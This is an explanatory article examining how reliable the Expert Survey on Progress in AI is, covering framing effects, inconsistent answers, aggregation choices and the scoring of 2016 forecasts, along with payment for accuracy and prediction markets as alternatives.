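# Reliability of surveys of AI researchers, and payment for accuracy or prediction markets as alternatives

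## How AI researchers are surveyed, and the complaint about their answers

Surveys of AI researchers are a common source of forecasts about AI. The organisers ask researchers when machines will be able to do particular tasks, from folding laundry to every human job, and how likely the consequences are to be good or disastrous. Much of the debate about these surveys concerns the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its results reach newspapers and policymakers presented as the opinion of the field.

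Some critics doubt that AI researchers' survey answers are reliable enough to justify how much people rely on them. They suspect that respondents write down first impressions, since nobody pays them more for being right. The usual proposed remedies are to pay respondents according to their accuracy or to let them bet on the outcomes in a prediction market.

### What a respondent sees

In October 2023 AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes this round of the survey and was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. The organisers found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%.

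The organisers deliberately gave the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people with strong views about the dangers of AI would have no special reason to accept. Curious recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the email linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers.

AI Impacts paid respondents $50, or the equivalent as a gift card or a donation to charity. In a pilot, it offered the money to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The people offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, and AI Impacts then extended the offer to everyone. It put the median time for the survey at 16 minutes, so the pay works out at nearly $190 an hour.

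AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which the 2023 questionnaire closely followed, opens by estimating that it will take 15 minutes and requesting, "Please just give us your current best guesses." No respondent gets every question. The software randomly selects which version or topic each person receives at each stage, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the method that the survey's leader, Katja Grace, published in October 2025. This design explains the small counts beside many results, since on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it.

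For each milestone, respondents give three year-and-probability pairs. Half of them see fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines can do the task. The other half see fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimate the probability for each. Each respondent gets the same format throughout.

A respondent assigned the block of questions on occupations has to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated. The respondent then names an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated and estimates when that will happen, and does the same for all occupations together. These questions require 18 numerical entries, and four narrower tasks, such as assembling a LEGO set or winning a mathematics competition, require 12 more. The respondent also answers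 questions about the long-run effects of AI on humanity.

Grace and her co-authors turn the answers into a single date in two steps. They fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, which gives that person's probability for every future year, and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst makes choices in both the fitting and the averaging. Because of the averaging, the headline date may not be the year to which any one researcher gave a 50% chance. If one researcher gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither researcher put the chance near 50%.

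### The two headline questions

The most quoted dates come from two questions about when machines will be able to outperform people at everything. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, as the survey defines it, once machines working without human help can do "every task" both better and at lower cost than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists once somebody could build machines to do any occupation better than people do it, and for less money. For both questions, respondents are to exclude work where being human is itself the qualification, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility regardless of adoption.

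In the combined forecast from the 2023 answers, HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, while FAOL has a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though the two definitions seem similar, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

AI Impacts took much longer to publish the next round. It collected the answers in December 2024, and in October 2025 the *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". They came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the publication, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. The table lists these dates alongside the earlier ones from Grace and colleagues.

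| Answers collected | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the two questions narrowed to 56 years in the latest round, but the organisers still do not know why it is so large. Participation fell, with AI Impacts receiving 2,052 replies from the 19,874 addresses it wrote to (10%). It kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers date from the end of 2024, so they do not reflect developments in AI in 2025 or 2026.

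### The complaint

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited in 2023. He declined after reading the questions, and gave his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some questions told respondents to assume that HLMI will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought the survey focused on how much to worry. He also doubted that most respondents to such surveys perform "a careful risk analysis". He proposed funding research that assesses each risk and benefit properly.

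A blunter version of the complaint appeared in January 2024, in a reader's comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey*, a newsletter post that called the 2023 survey results "full of contradictions". The commenter thought that people answer these surveys quickly and without much thought because the format gives them no reward for accuracy, so they write down their first impulse without checking it. In an addition to the comment, the commenter suggested a kind of prediction-market survey in which each respondent would get $100 or so to allocate among the questions as they saw fit, but did not work out how the stakes would pay off.

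Dietterich objected to the absence of analysis, which money alone would not supply, because a respondent with a bonus at stake still has only the evidence and methods that exist. The commenter instead assumed that respondents could do better if they tried, and that money would make them try. Neither offered a measurement of how much thought respondents gave.

The known facts about the survey are consistent with the complaint but don't prove it. Sixteen minutes leaves only moments for each number, though someone who has spent years on a question can answer it that quickly. But only 7.6% of respondents told Grace and colleagues that they had given "a great deal" of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. The organisers cite this low figure as evidence that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, and it is good evidence of that. It also means that most respondents had no long-considered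 forecast to draw on.

### Three meanings of reliability

Disputes about ESPAI often run together several things that "reliable" can mean.

A respondent is consistent if they would give the same answer when a question is asked in a different way. AI Impacts usually gives each version of a question to a different random group, rather than asking one person both. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording or format affected them, which survey researchers call a framing effect. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates may be a framing effect, to the extent that the two questions describe the same event.

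Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doubted that the respondents would represent the field. She ignored her invitation and suggested to Scientific American that other busy people would too, leaving a more junior sample. The organisers looked up public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents, and the results partly supported her. People with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the base rate, and researchers in industry were also less common among respondents. But respondents' citation counts made no significant difference to the HLMI forecast, so the shortage of senior people probably had little effect on the forecast date. Mitchell also objected that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. This objection is about who counts as part of the field, so even a full response would not resolve it.

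The organisers claim little about accuracy, meaning whether the forecasts come true. Their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and Grace and colleagues see signs in the answers that the respondents are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions. One sign is disagreement, because when people give widely different dates for one event, most of them must be far off. The average could still be good, since individual errors can cancel, but only to the extent that they point in different directions. If most researchers share the same mistaken hunch, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of that hunch without correcting it.

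Careless answering would make answers less consistent and probably less accurate, but the sample could still be representative of the field. Even a representative group that answers carefully and gives the same date however the question is asked can be wrong by decades.

### Scoring forecasts and paying for them

Accuracy needs a measure, and the usual one for probabilities is the Brier score. Write each outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the questions:

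Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability for question i, oᵢ the outcome and N the number of questions. Lower is better. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that a robot will fold laundry as well as a shop employee by some date, and a 30% chance that one will wire a house by then. The date comes, and robots can do the laundry but not the wiring. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A colleague who shrugged and said 50% to both would score 0.25.

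Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. This does not prove insight. In the laundry example, exactly half of the events happened, so the colleague who said 50% each time was perfectly calibrated but gave no information about which robot to expect. Calibration also cannot be established from one event, so whether or not HLMI has arrived by 2047, the outcome will not show whether 50% was the right probability to state in 2023.

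Payment may or may not depend on such a score. The $50 from AI Impacts is a flat payment, which respondents receive whatever numbers they enter. It was meant to give people a reason to take part, and it does, but it gives them no financial reason to spend extra time on a difficult question. Under payment for accuracy, better forecasts earn more, so extra thought can earn extra money. Pride, curiosity and professional conscience may motivate people under either scheme, and experiments are needed to find out how much money adds to these motives.

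A prediction market pays for accuracy through trade. People buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, for example $1, if an event happens by a given date, and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30 cents, you can read the price as a probability of about 30%. A trader who believes the true chance is 50% expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, so they have a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. People who think the chance is lower than the price implies have a reason to sell. Traders can also stay out of questions on which they have no view, whereas survey respondents face whatever questions the software draws. The commenter's $100 would give respondents some of that freedom, since they could put their money on the questions they felt they knew something about.

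### What the survey is for

Grace defends ESPAI even though, as she writes in the AI Impacts *FAQ*, there is little reason to think its forecasts are highly reliable. She says people should treat them as rough estimates and as a prompt for more dedicated analysis, and she gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

Grace's first reason is that the survey records what researchers believe. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity, which would be reassuring if true. A survey can show that this is false even if every probability in it is poor. Her second reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already betting on how large the benefits and harms will be, and Grace would rather rely on the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than on the unspoken guess of whichever official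 has to decide.

A policymaker who plans around 2047 needs an accurate forecast, while someone who only wants to know whether researchers are worried needs a representative sample. Grace is right that a bad forecasting record would not undermine the survey for the second purpose, but the answers still need to be consistent. If a researcher would have given a date decades earlier or later had the question been worded differently, it is hard to say which answer matches their belief.

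## What the answers show about how carefully they were given

Survey researchers call it satisficing when a respondent gives the first acceptable answer to a question instead of working out the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick set out the standard account in 1991, borrowing the word from the economist Herbert Simon. To answer well, a respondent has to work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant facts, combine them into a judgement and express that judgement in the form the survey requires. Respondents who satisfice either do every step carelessly or skip the search and the judgement and give an answer that looks reasonable.

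Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is hard and when the respondent is less able or less motivated to answer it. The ESPAI questions about dates are about as hard as survey questions get. AI researchers are good with numbers, but few had thought much about these dates beforehand, and they were paid $50 whatever they answered. So there is some reason to expect satisficing in their answers.

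Careless answering is harder to detect in the ESPAI questions about dates, because Krosnick's signs mostly concern questions with a list of options: people choose the first option that seems all right, agree with whatever statement they see, or pick "don't know". The ESPAI questions about dates have only empty boxes for numbers. Respondents could skip them, but few did. In 2023, the question they skipped most often was how many years it would take to automate the work of AI researchers, and 90% of those who saw it still answered. The nearest equivalents to Krosnick's signs are answers that change with the question's format, break the rules of probability or overlook something that has already happened, and ESPAI has examples of all three.

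### Dates that depend on the question

In every round, the 50% date for FAOL has been more than half a century later than the date for HLMI. Nothing in the definitions justifies this order, since FAOL requires only that someone could build the machines.

Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that might help explain the gap. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the FAOL question came after questions about particular occupations. The second difference could matter a lot, because in the 2023 forecasts the 50% dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were later than the date for HLMI, even though HLMI covers every task in both jobs. So people give later dates as soon as they think about a particular job, before they reach the question about all jobs.

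The format of the answer matters too, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, the combined forecast of the 875 people who stated years for given probabilities was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. For the 837 people who stated probabilities for given years, the date was 2057. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get its published date of 2047, so using only one format would have made that date 7 years earlier or 10 years later.

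The effect went in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also reports it in a separate 2019 survey, which asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. This consistency is evidence against the crudest version of the complaint, that people typed numbers at random, because random answers wouldn't keep giving later dates in the same format.

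The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year drop in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, one of the main findings of the 2023 round. But the date also fell within a single format. Among people who stated years, Grace and colleagues found that the trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme answers) fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers changed their minds than evidence for any particular date.

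Grace made a similar comparison before ESPAI, in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015). People who were asked directly expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years. But when the economist Robin Hanson informally asked researchers about progress in their own subfields, most said their subfield had covered only 5% to 10% of the remaining distance in the past 20 years. At that pace, the rest would take centuries. Grace listed nine possible explanations for the gap, including that one or both questions were hopelessly difficult and the answers meaningless.

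ESPAI has since asked a much larger sample a similar question. Respondents estimated how far their area had progressed towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and ESPAI extended that rate into the future. In 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI but far from the 93 years for FAOL. This is a rough check, since it assumes a constant pace and nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do everything. Still, the questions about progress and HLMI were quite different but led to similar dates, which would be unlikely if the answers were arbitrary.

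### Impossible answers and finished tasks

An event cannot be less likely to happen within 20 years than within 10, yet 206 people in 2023 gave lower probabilities for longer periods (196 elsewhere in the paper). Grace and colleagues removed 555 such answers out of 17,793, or about 3%. The people who gave them made up 7.5% of respondents to these questions, compared with 5% in 2022. If nearly all of them were in the half of the sample that stated probabilities, about 15% of that half made the error.

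Many of these people had probably misread the question. Suppose someone writes 20%, 50% and 30% for 10, 20 and 50 years. These make sense as a 20% chance in the first decade, 50% in the second and 30% after that, but the correct entries would then have been 20%, 70% and 100%. The organisers suspected this mistake, so when someone had given falling probabilities at least once, they also removed that person's other answers if the numbers in each added up to 100, which excluded another 117 answers. The 206 people gave an average of 2.7 impossible answers each, and a typical respondent faced six or seven of these questions, so a persistent misunderstanding seems more likely than typing errors.

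A careful reader would have made this mistake less often, so it is some evidence of carelessness. But the 3% is not an estimate of how many answers were careless, because it would leave out anyone who typed 10%, 20% and 50% without thinking and include anyone who thought hard about the wrong question.

The organisers also suspected that some people had misunderstood another question, which asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with, for example, half as much funding or half as many researchers. They got many more answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% than they expected.

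Forecasts for tasks that machines could arguably already do are harder to interpret. ESPAI includes a question about when AI will play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In July 2019 Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University published results from Pluribus, a program that beat top human players at Texas hold 'em. Zhang and colleagues dropped the question from their 2019 survey because they considered the task achieved. AI Impacts kept it in 2022 and 2023, along with the questions about every other task from 2016, and respondents still gave dates. Those who answered in years in 2023 gave forecasts only about one year shorter than respondents had in 2022, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

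The questionnaire gave respondents no obvious way to say that a task was finished, so their answers don't necessarily show that they weren't paying attention. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has three boxes for each task and no "already done" option, and according to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, almost all the questions stayed the same. Respondents could type a zero, and a few did. In 2016, before Pluribus existed, at least one of the 20 people who gave years for poker entered zero for the 10% chance, and at least one entered zero for the 90% chance. But most people would probably take a question about "how many years until" something happens to mean that it hasn't happened yet.

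The combined forecast could not have shown a past date anyway, because the curves that the organisers fit to the answers start at the time of the survey. It is also arguable whether the task had been done, since beating professionals at a table is not the same as winning a large tournament. Each person got four tasks at random from a list of 39, so someone who works on computer vision may not have heard of Pluribus. A quick search would have told them about it, but they apparently didn't search. That is consistent with people answering from memory, though the organisers had asked only for best guesses.

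### From the raw answers to a headline date

Respondents disagreed a great deal, which the headline dates don't show. Adamczewski examined the 2023 answers as people typed them. In the table below, the range in brackets covers the middle 70% of answers.

| What respondents filled in | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
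| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0% to 50%) | 0% (0% to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4% to 75%) | 2% (0% to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10% to 95%) | 10% (0% to 60%) |

The format's effect is visible without any curve fitting. The median person who stated years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median person who stated probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40. The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both formats, so its cause does not depend on the format.

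All the median answers in years are round numbers, mostly multiples of ten. Nobody arrived at exactly 20, 50 and 100 by detailed calculation. But sensible people also round when they are very unsure, since it would be hard to defend 23 years over 20.

The spread of answers is harder to reconcile with the idea that the field has a shared forecast. At least 15% of the people who stated probabilities gave HLMI no chance of arriving within 10 years, and at least another 15% gave it a chance of 50% or more. Some of those who stated years wrote "never", which the organisers recorded as 100 million years. The average time until a 90% chance of FAOL is therefore about a million years, as it would be if one person in a hundred wrote "never".

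Averaging probabilities, as the organisers do, avoids this problem. Adamczewski compared their mean with the median probability for each year and found that the two can differ a lot. For FAOL by 2040 or 2060, most people's curves are near zero, but a minority give high probabilities and pull the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, with the mean in between.

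Adamczewski also preferred to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, on the grounds that they are two versions of one question. The table shows how much these choices matter. (The FAOL date in the second row differs slightly from the published 2116 because the calculation is not quite the same.)

| Answers used and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
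| HLMI only, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

So the same set of answers can support a headline year of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Adamczewski had moderate confidence that pooling the two questions was an improvement, but very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. Another way to combine answers, the geometric mean of the odds, gives extreme answers more weight. If two people say 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1%. This method doesn't work for this survey, though, because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the whole result zero.

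The fitting step mattered much less. The organisers' curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve turned into 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were very poor, but when Adamczewski replaced them with curves that passed through every point, the combined forecast barely changed.

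Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Asking the same people again

One way to test how firmly people hold their views is to ask them again later. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had responded to the 2016 ESPAI, giving each person the same definition of HLMI and the same format as before. They heard back from 84 and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers. The group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

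Answers in the two formats changed differently. For the 27 people who stated years, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40. A little over three years had passed, so someone who had not changed their mind would have said about 44, and this group was fairly stable. The 22 people who stated probabilities became much more sceptical. Their median chance of HLMI within 20 years fell from 10% to 4%, and within 40 years from 22% to 10%. Taken alone, this second group's change was statistically significant (p = 0.03). It is hard to see why news about AI over the same three years would have affected only one group. With groups this small, the difference could easily be luck.

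The recontact study is limited evidence of how carefully people answered, because people can reasonably change their minds in three years, and a group average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. It does suggest that the average is not wildly unstable. So does the 50% date of 2060 from the new respondents Zhang and colleagues recruited in 2019, which is close to the 2058 date for the 2016 sample under the same method, although the definition had changed.

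In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between when respondents expected human-level AI and when they expected milestones such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel (p = 0.70 in one model and 0.79 in another). If respondents had worked from a general picture of how fast AI is moving, those who thought human-level AI was close should have given earlier dates for the milestones too. However, each person dated only three milestones, and the average milestone had fewer than 40 forecasts, so the survey could have missed a modest link. A respondent could also consistently expect AI to master the near-term tasks quickly but take a very long time to gain the last few abilities.

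### Small probabilities and extinction

The answers about human extinction may also be unreliable because most people have little practice with small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those feel like small numbers.

A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues describe as an extreme example of this problem, asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. People who first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than people who did not. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

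The experiment changed two things at once. As Katja Grace notes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the people who saw the examples also had to answer in the form "1 in X", while a percentage box encourages whole numbers. She gives several reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to AI researchers. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those were also failed attempts at tiny numbers. And as far as she knows, the result has been found only once. She also rightly points out that lower answers are not necessarily better. A list of lightning strikes and similar accidents could pull estimates down for no good reason. Nobody has reported running the same test on AI researchers, so it is unclear how much of the 5% comes from the percentage box.

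ESPAI asked about extinction risk in several ways, so its answers can be checked against each other. In 2023 one group gave the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave the chance that this would happen because humans failed to control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median was higher, at 10% compared with 5%. But answers bunch at 5% and 10%, so a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The share of people who gave at least 10% was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These answers are quite consistent compared with the answers about dates.

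Grace's main defence of the 5% figure is that people who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. This is a good reply to the claim that worried people flooded the survey and pushed the number up, but a weak one to the complaint that the answers were first impressions. People who had at most chatted about the subject a few times had no considered probability to report, so they presumably came up with one on the spot. Their median may match everyone else's because 5% is just what people write for something unlikely that they can't rule out.

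More thought went with somewhat higher answers. Grace and colleagues give a median of 9% on the extinction questions for people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". This could be because thinking about the risk makes people more worried, or because worried people think about it more. (Their appendix also has a table in which 71% of this group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but another table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%, and these can't both be right.)

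Even if respondents answer carefully, they may differ from the people who didn't reply. The 15% response rate in 2023 was respectable for a survey of this size. O'Donovan and colleagues got 4% in a large survey of AI researchers published in 2025, according to AI Impacts, and an older analysis of online surveys suggests about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. Few people seem to have quit the 2023 survey because of its content. Of the 3,270 who opened it, 492 answered nothing, and 95% of the rest reached the end. The opinions of those who never opened it are unknown. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people why they had declined to take part, but only 12 explained, and two of them included objections to this kind of research among their reasons.

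### Does inconsistency mean haste?

Careful people could have given many of the inconsistent answers that the critics would expect from people who write down their first impulse.

Some of the questions are ambiguous. A thoughtful respondent could take "every task" to mean the sort of thing people test AI systems on, and "every occupation" to include years of responsibility for patients or staff, and so give very different dates for the two. To catch such problems, AI Impacts asked test respondents to talk aloud as they took the survey about what the questions meant and how they were thinking about their answers. It also tested new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. But people are likely to take more care when an interviewer is listening than when they have clicked on a link in an email, so the interviews can show that people are able to understand the questions, but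 not how hard the other respondents tried.

Each format went to a different random group, so no individual researcher was observed giving both 2040 and 2057. The groups were large enough for a fair comparison, but the 17-year difference is an average effect. We can't tell from the data whether most people would have shifted a little or some would have shifted a lot.

The most important alternative explanation is that researchers are uncertain. Suppose a researcher has thought hard about HLMI and concluded that it could take anywhere from 10 to 100 years. When asked for the year with a 50% chance, the researcher finds 20 years from now acceptable. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the researcher finds 30% acceptable too, although the two answers conflict. The researcher has no precise belief to report, so small cues, such as the years printed on the form, influence the answers. Adamczewski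 mentions a similar view, that expert opinion on these questions may be undefined or unstable. On this account, more effort wouldn't help much, because researchers lack the evidence to be more precise.

Averaging cancels some of the individual errors in ESPAI, as defenders of the survey can reply, but it doesn't remove the effect of the format, which pushes a whole group the same way. In 2023, people who had published at the two conferences from earlier rounds and people who had published only at the newly added venues gave average HLMI dates about three months apart. For most of the individual tasks the difference was less than half a year, so the averages are not just noise.

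Not every change in wording affects the answers. In 2023, half of the people asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research saw an extra example of such research, on bias in AI systems, and it made no detectable difference to their answers. The large effects occur mainly when respondents have to give a number about the distant future. We would expect this if uncertainty were the main cause, but guessing is also most tempting on those questions, so the pattern doesn't rule out haste.

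Telling haste from uncertainty requires knowing how inconsistency varies with effort. The gap between the formats should be smaller among people who took longer over the questions if haste is the problem, and about the same for fast and slow respondents if uncertainty is. AI Impacts has been able to check this since the first round. Its printout of the 2016 questionnaire shows that the survey recorded the times of the first click, last click and submission on each page. For 2023, though, Grace and colleagues report only an estimated median time for the whole survey.

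Even page times would be imperfect evidence, because a slow respondent may have been distracted and a fast one may have settled the question years ago. Researchers could also look at how much respondents had already thought about the subject. The anonymised 2023 answers are public, so anyone could check whether the two formats give closer dates among people who had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. That group would be small, and its members chose to think about the subject, so they may differ from the rest in other ways. A cleaner test would raise effort for a random half of the sample, for example by paying those people for accuracy.

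## How the forecasts of AI researchers have turned out

Inconsistent answers can still average out to a good forecast, and comparing the forecasts with events shows whether they did. This is not yet possible for HLMI or FAOL, but in 2016 AI Impacts also asked about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay, and many of the dates that researchers gave have now passed.

### Scoring the 2016 survey

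Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts in February 2023, in a post for AI Impacts. He took the medians from the respondents who had stated years for given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). He left out those who had stated probabilities for fixed dates, because the nearest of those dates was ten years after the survey. (It passed in 2026, so somebody could now score that half too.)

The wording of the questions made the outcomes hard to judge. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab with ample resources could have gotten AI to do it in under a year, even if no lab wanted to try. Labs seldom announce what they could do but haven't done, so Levermore looked for public achievements. He compared those made by February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey, with the forecasts for 5.5 years, subtracting the year that the definition allows.

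This method probably undercounts the feasible tasks. A lab might have beaten the best Angry Birds players if it had spent a year on the game, but few labs have a reason to. Levermore's rule also excludes unpublished work. According to a note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he did not change his verdicts when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, even though the model's abilities seem to have existed by February.

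He estimated that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 15. The survey medians implied about 9, so the forecast total was nearly right. Because an accurate total can hide large errors on individual tasks, he also calculated a Brier score.

For that, Levermore needed a probability at 5.5 years. Respondents hadn't given one, so he rounded down to the nearest probability they had given. For writing simple Python programs, for example, the medians were 3 years for a 10% chance and 10 years for a 50% chance, so he counted the forecast as 10%. With this rounding, 24 tasks had a forecast of 10% or less, and AI did six of them. It did three of the seven tasks at 50% and the only task at 90%, which was poker. He then worked out how the experts would have scored with different dates.

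| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Survey medians | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| All dates 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) |
| All dates 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |

He concluded that the experts had done fairly well, and that readers who distrusted their forecasts should move slightly towards them.

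The comparison leaves out a simple alternative, which is to give every task the same probability. If that probability is 10 in 32, the share of tasks that AI actually did, the score is (10/32) × (22/32), or about 0.215. The survey's score is, more precisely, 0.2125, which is lower and therefore better, but only by about 0.002. Choosing 10 in 32 requires hindsight, but the exact figure hardly matters. Giving every task 20% would have scored about 0.23, which is still better than any of the shifted forecasts.

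So the survey was about right on how much AI would do overall, but its dates for individual tasks added almost nothing to its score. The average score over all possible random orders of the dates is about 0.27. Levermore's shuffled result seems to point the other way, but it comes from only one random order. The survey beat the average because respondents knew something about which tasks AI would do sooner. It lost most of that gain by giving a chance of 10% or less to a large group of tasks, a quarter of which AI went on to do.

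Levermore thought his shortcuts had made the experts' score 5% to 10% worse, but the rounding, at least, doesn't seem to have made it worse. Drawing straight lines between the three points for each task and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives a score of about 0.216. Some successes then add less to the score, but the probability for Angry Birds rises to 80%, which adds much more. The rounding did exaggerate the effect of moving the dates, because 17 of the 32 tasks had their 10% or 50% point at exactly five years, just inside the cut-off. With straight lines, the score is about 0.23 if all the dates are 1.5 times later and about 0.25 if they are 1.5 times sooner, so the original dates still score best, but by a smaller margin.

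The verdicts affect the survey's score more than the rounding does. Levermore first scored the survey at 0.19, then changed two verdicts after readers commented. He decided that AI had not beaten the best StarCraft players, which left the score unchanged because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. He also decided that AI could explain its moves in computer games, partly because ChatGPT had explained its Scrabble moves to him. This second change raised the score by 0.025, more than ten times the survey's margin over the flat forecast. Thirty-two tasks with debatable outcomes are too few to show whether the experts beat someone who knew only the overall pace of progress.

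### The same questions in 2022

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk from June 2023, also judged the 2016 forecasts "just right". He compared the year in which each task had an even chance with the year in which AI did it, and found six forecasts too early and six too late. Only Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range. The median for an essay good enough to get high marks in a high school history class was 2023, and he judged that AI reached that standard in 2023. (Levermore had it as unmet in February. Counting it as done would raise his score to about 0.24, worse than a flat forecast of 11 in 32.)

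Alexander then checked the 2022 survey, which asked mostly new respondents the same questions. AI did nine of the tasks earlier than they expected and none later. For eight of the nine, they had put the chance of it happening so soon below 10%. Alexander's 2016 table counts making video from a new angle and transcribing speech as done, but his 2022 table does not. Counting them as done in both would make the record of the 2022 forecasts worse.

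AI had already done some of these tasks, like the poker one, which may have confused respondents. But that doesn't explain the median forecasts of four to ten years for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey. Across all the tasks, the correlation between the order the experts expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspected that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a specific date. He cited Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of advanced AI always put it about 30 years away. On this account, respondents in both 2016 and 2022 took "hard but not impossible" to mean five to ten years away, and the 2016 group was lucky that the tasks took about that long. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical task moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if respondents had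 a fixed date in mind, and six years, as expected if they always gave the same number of years.

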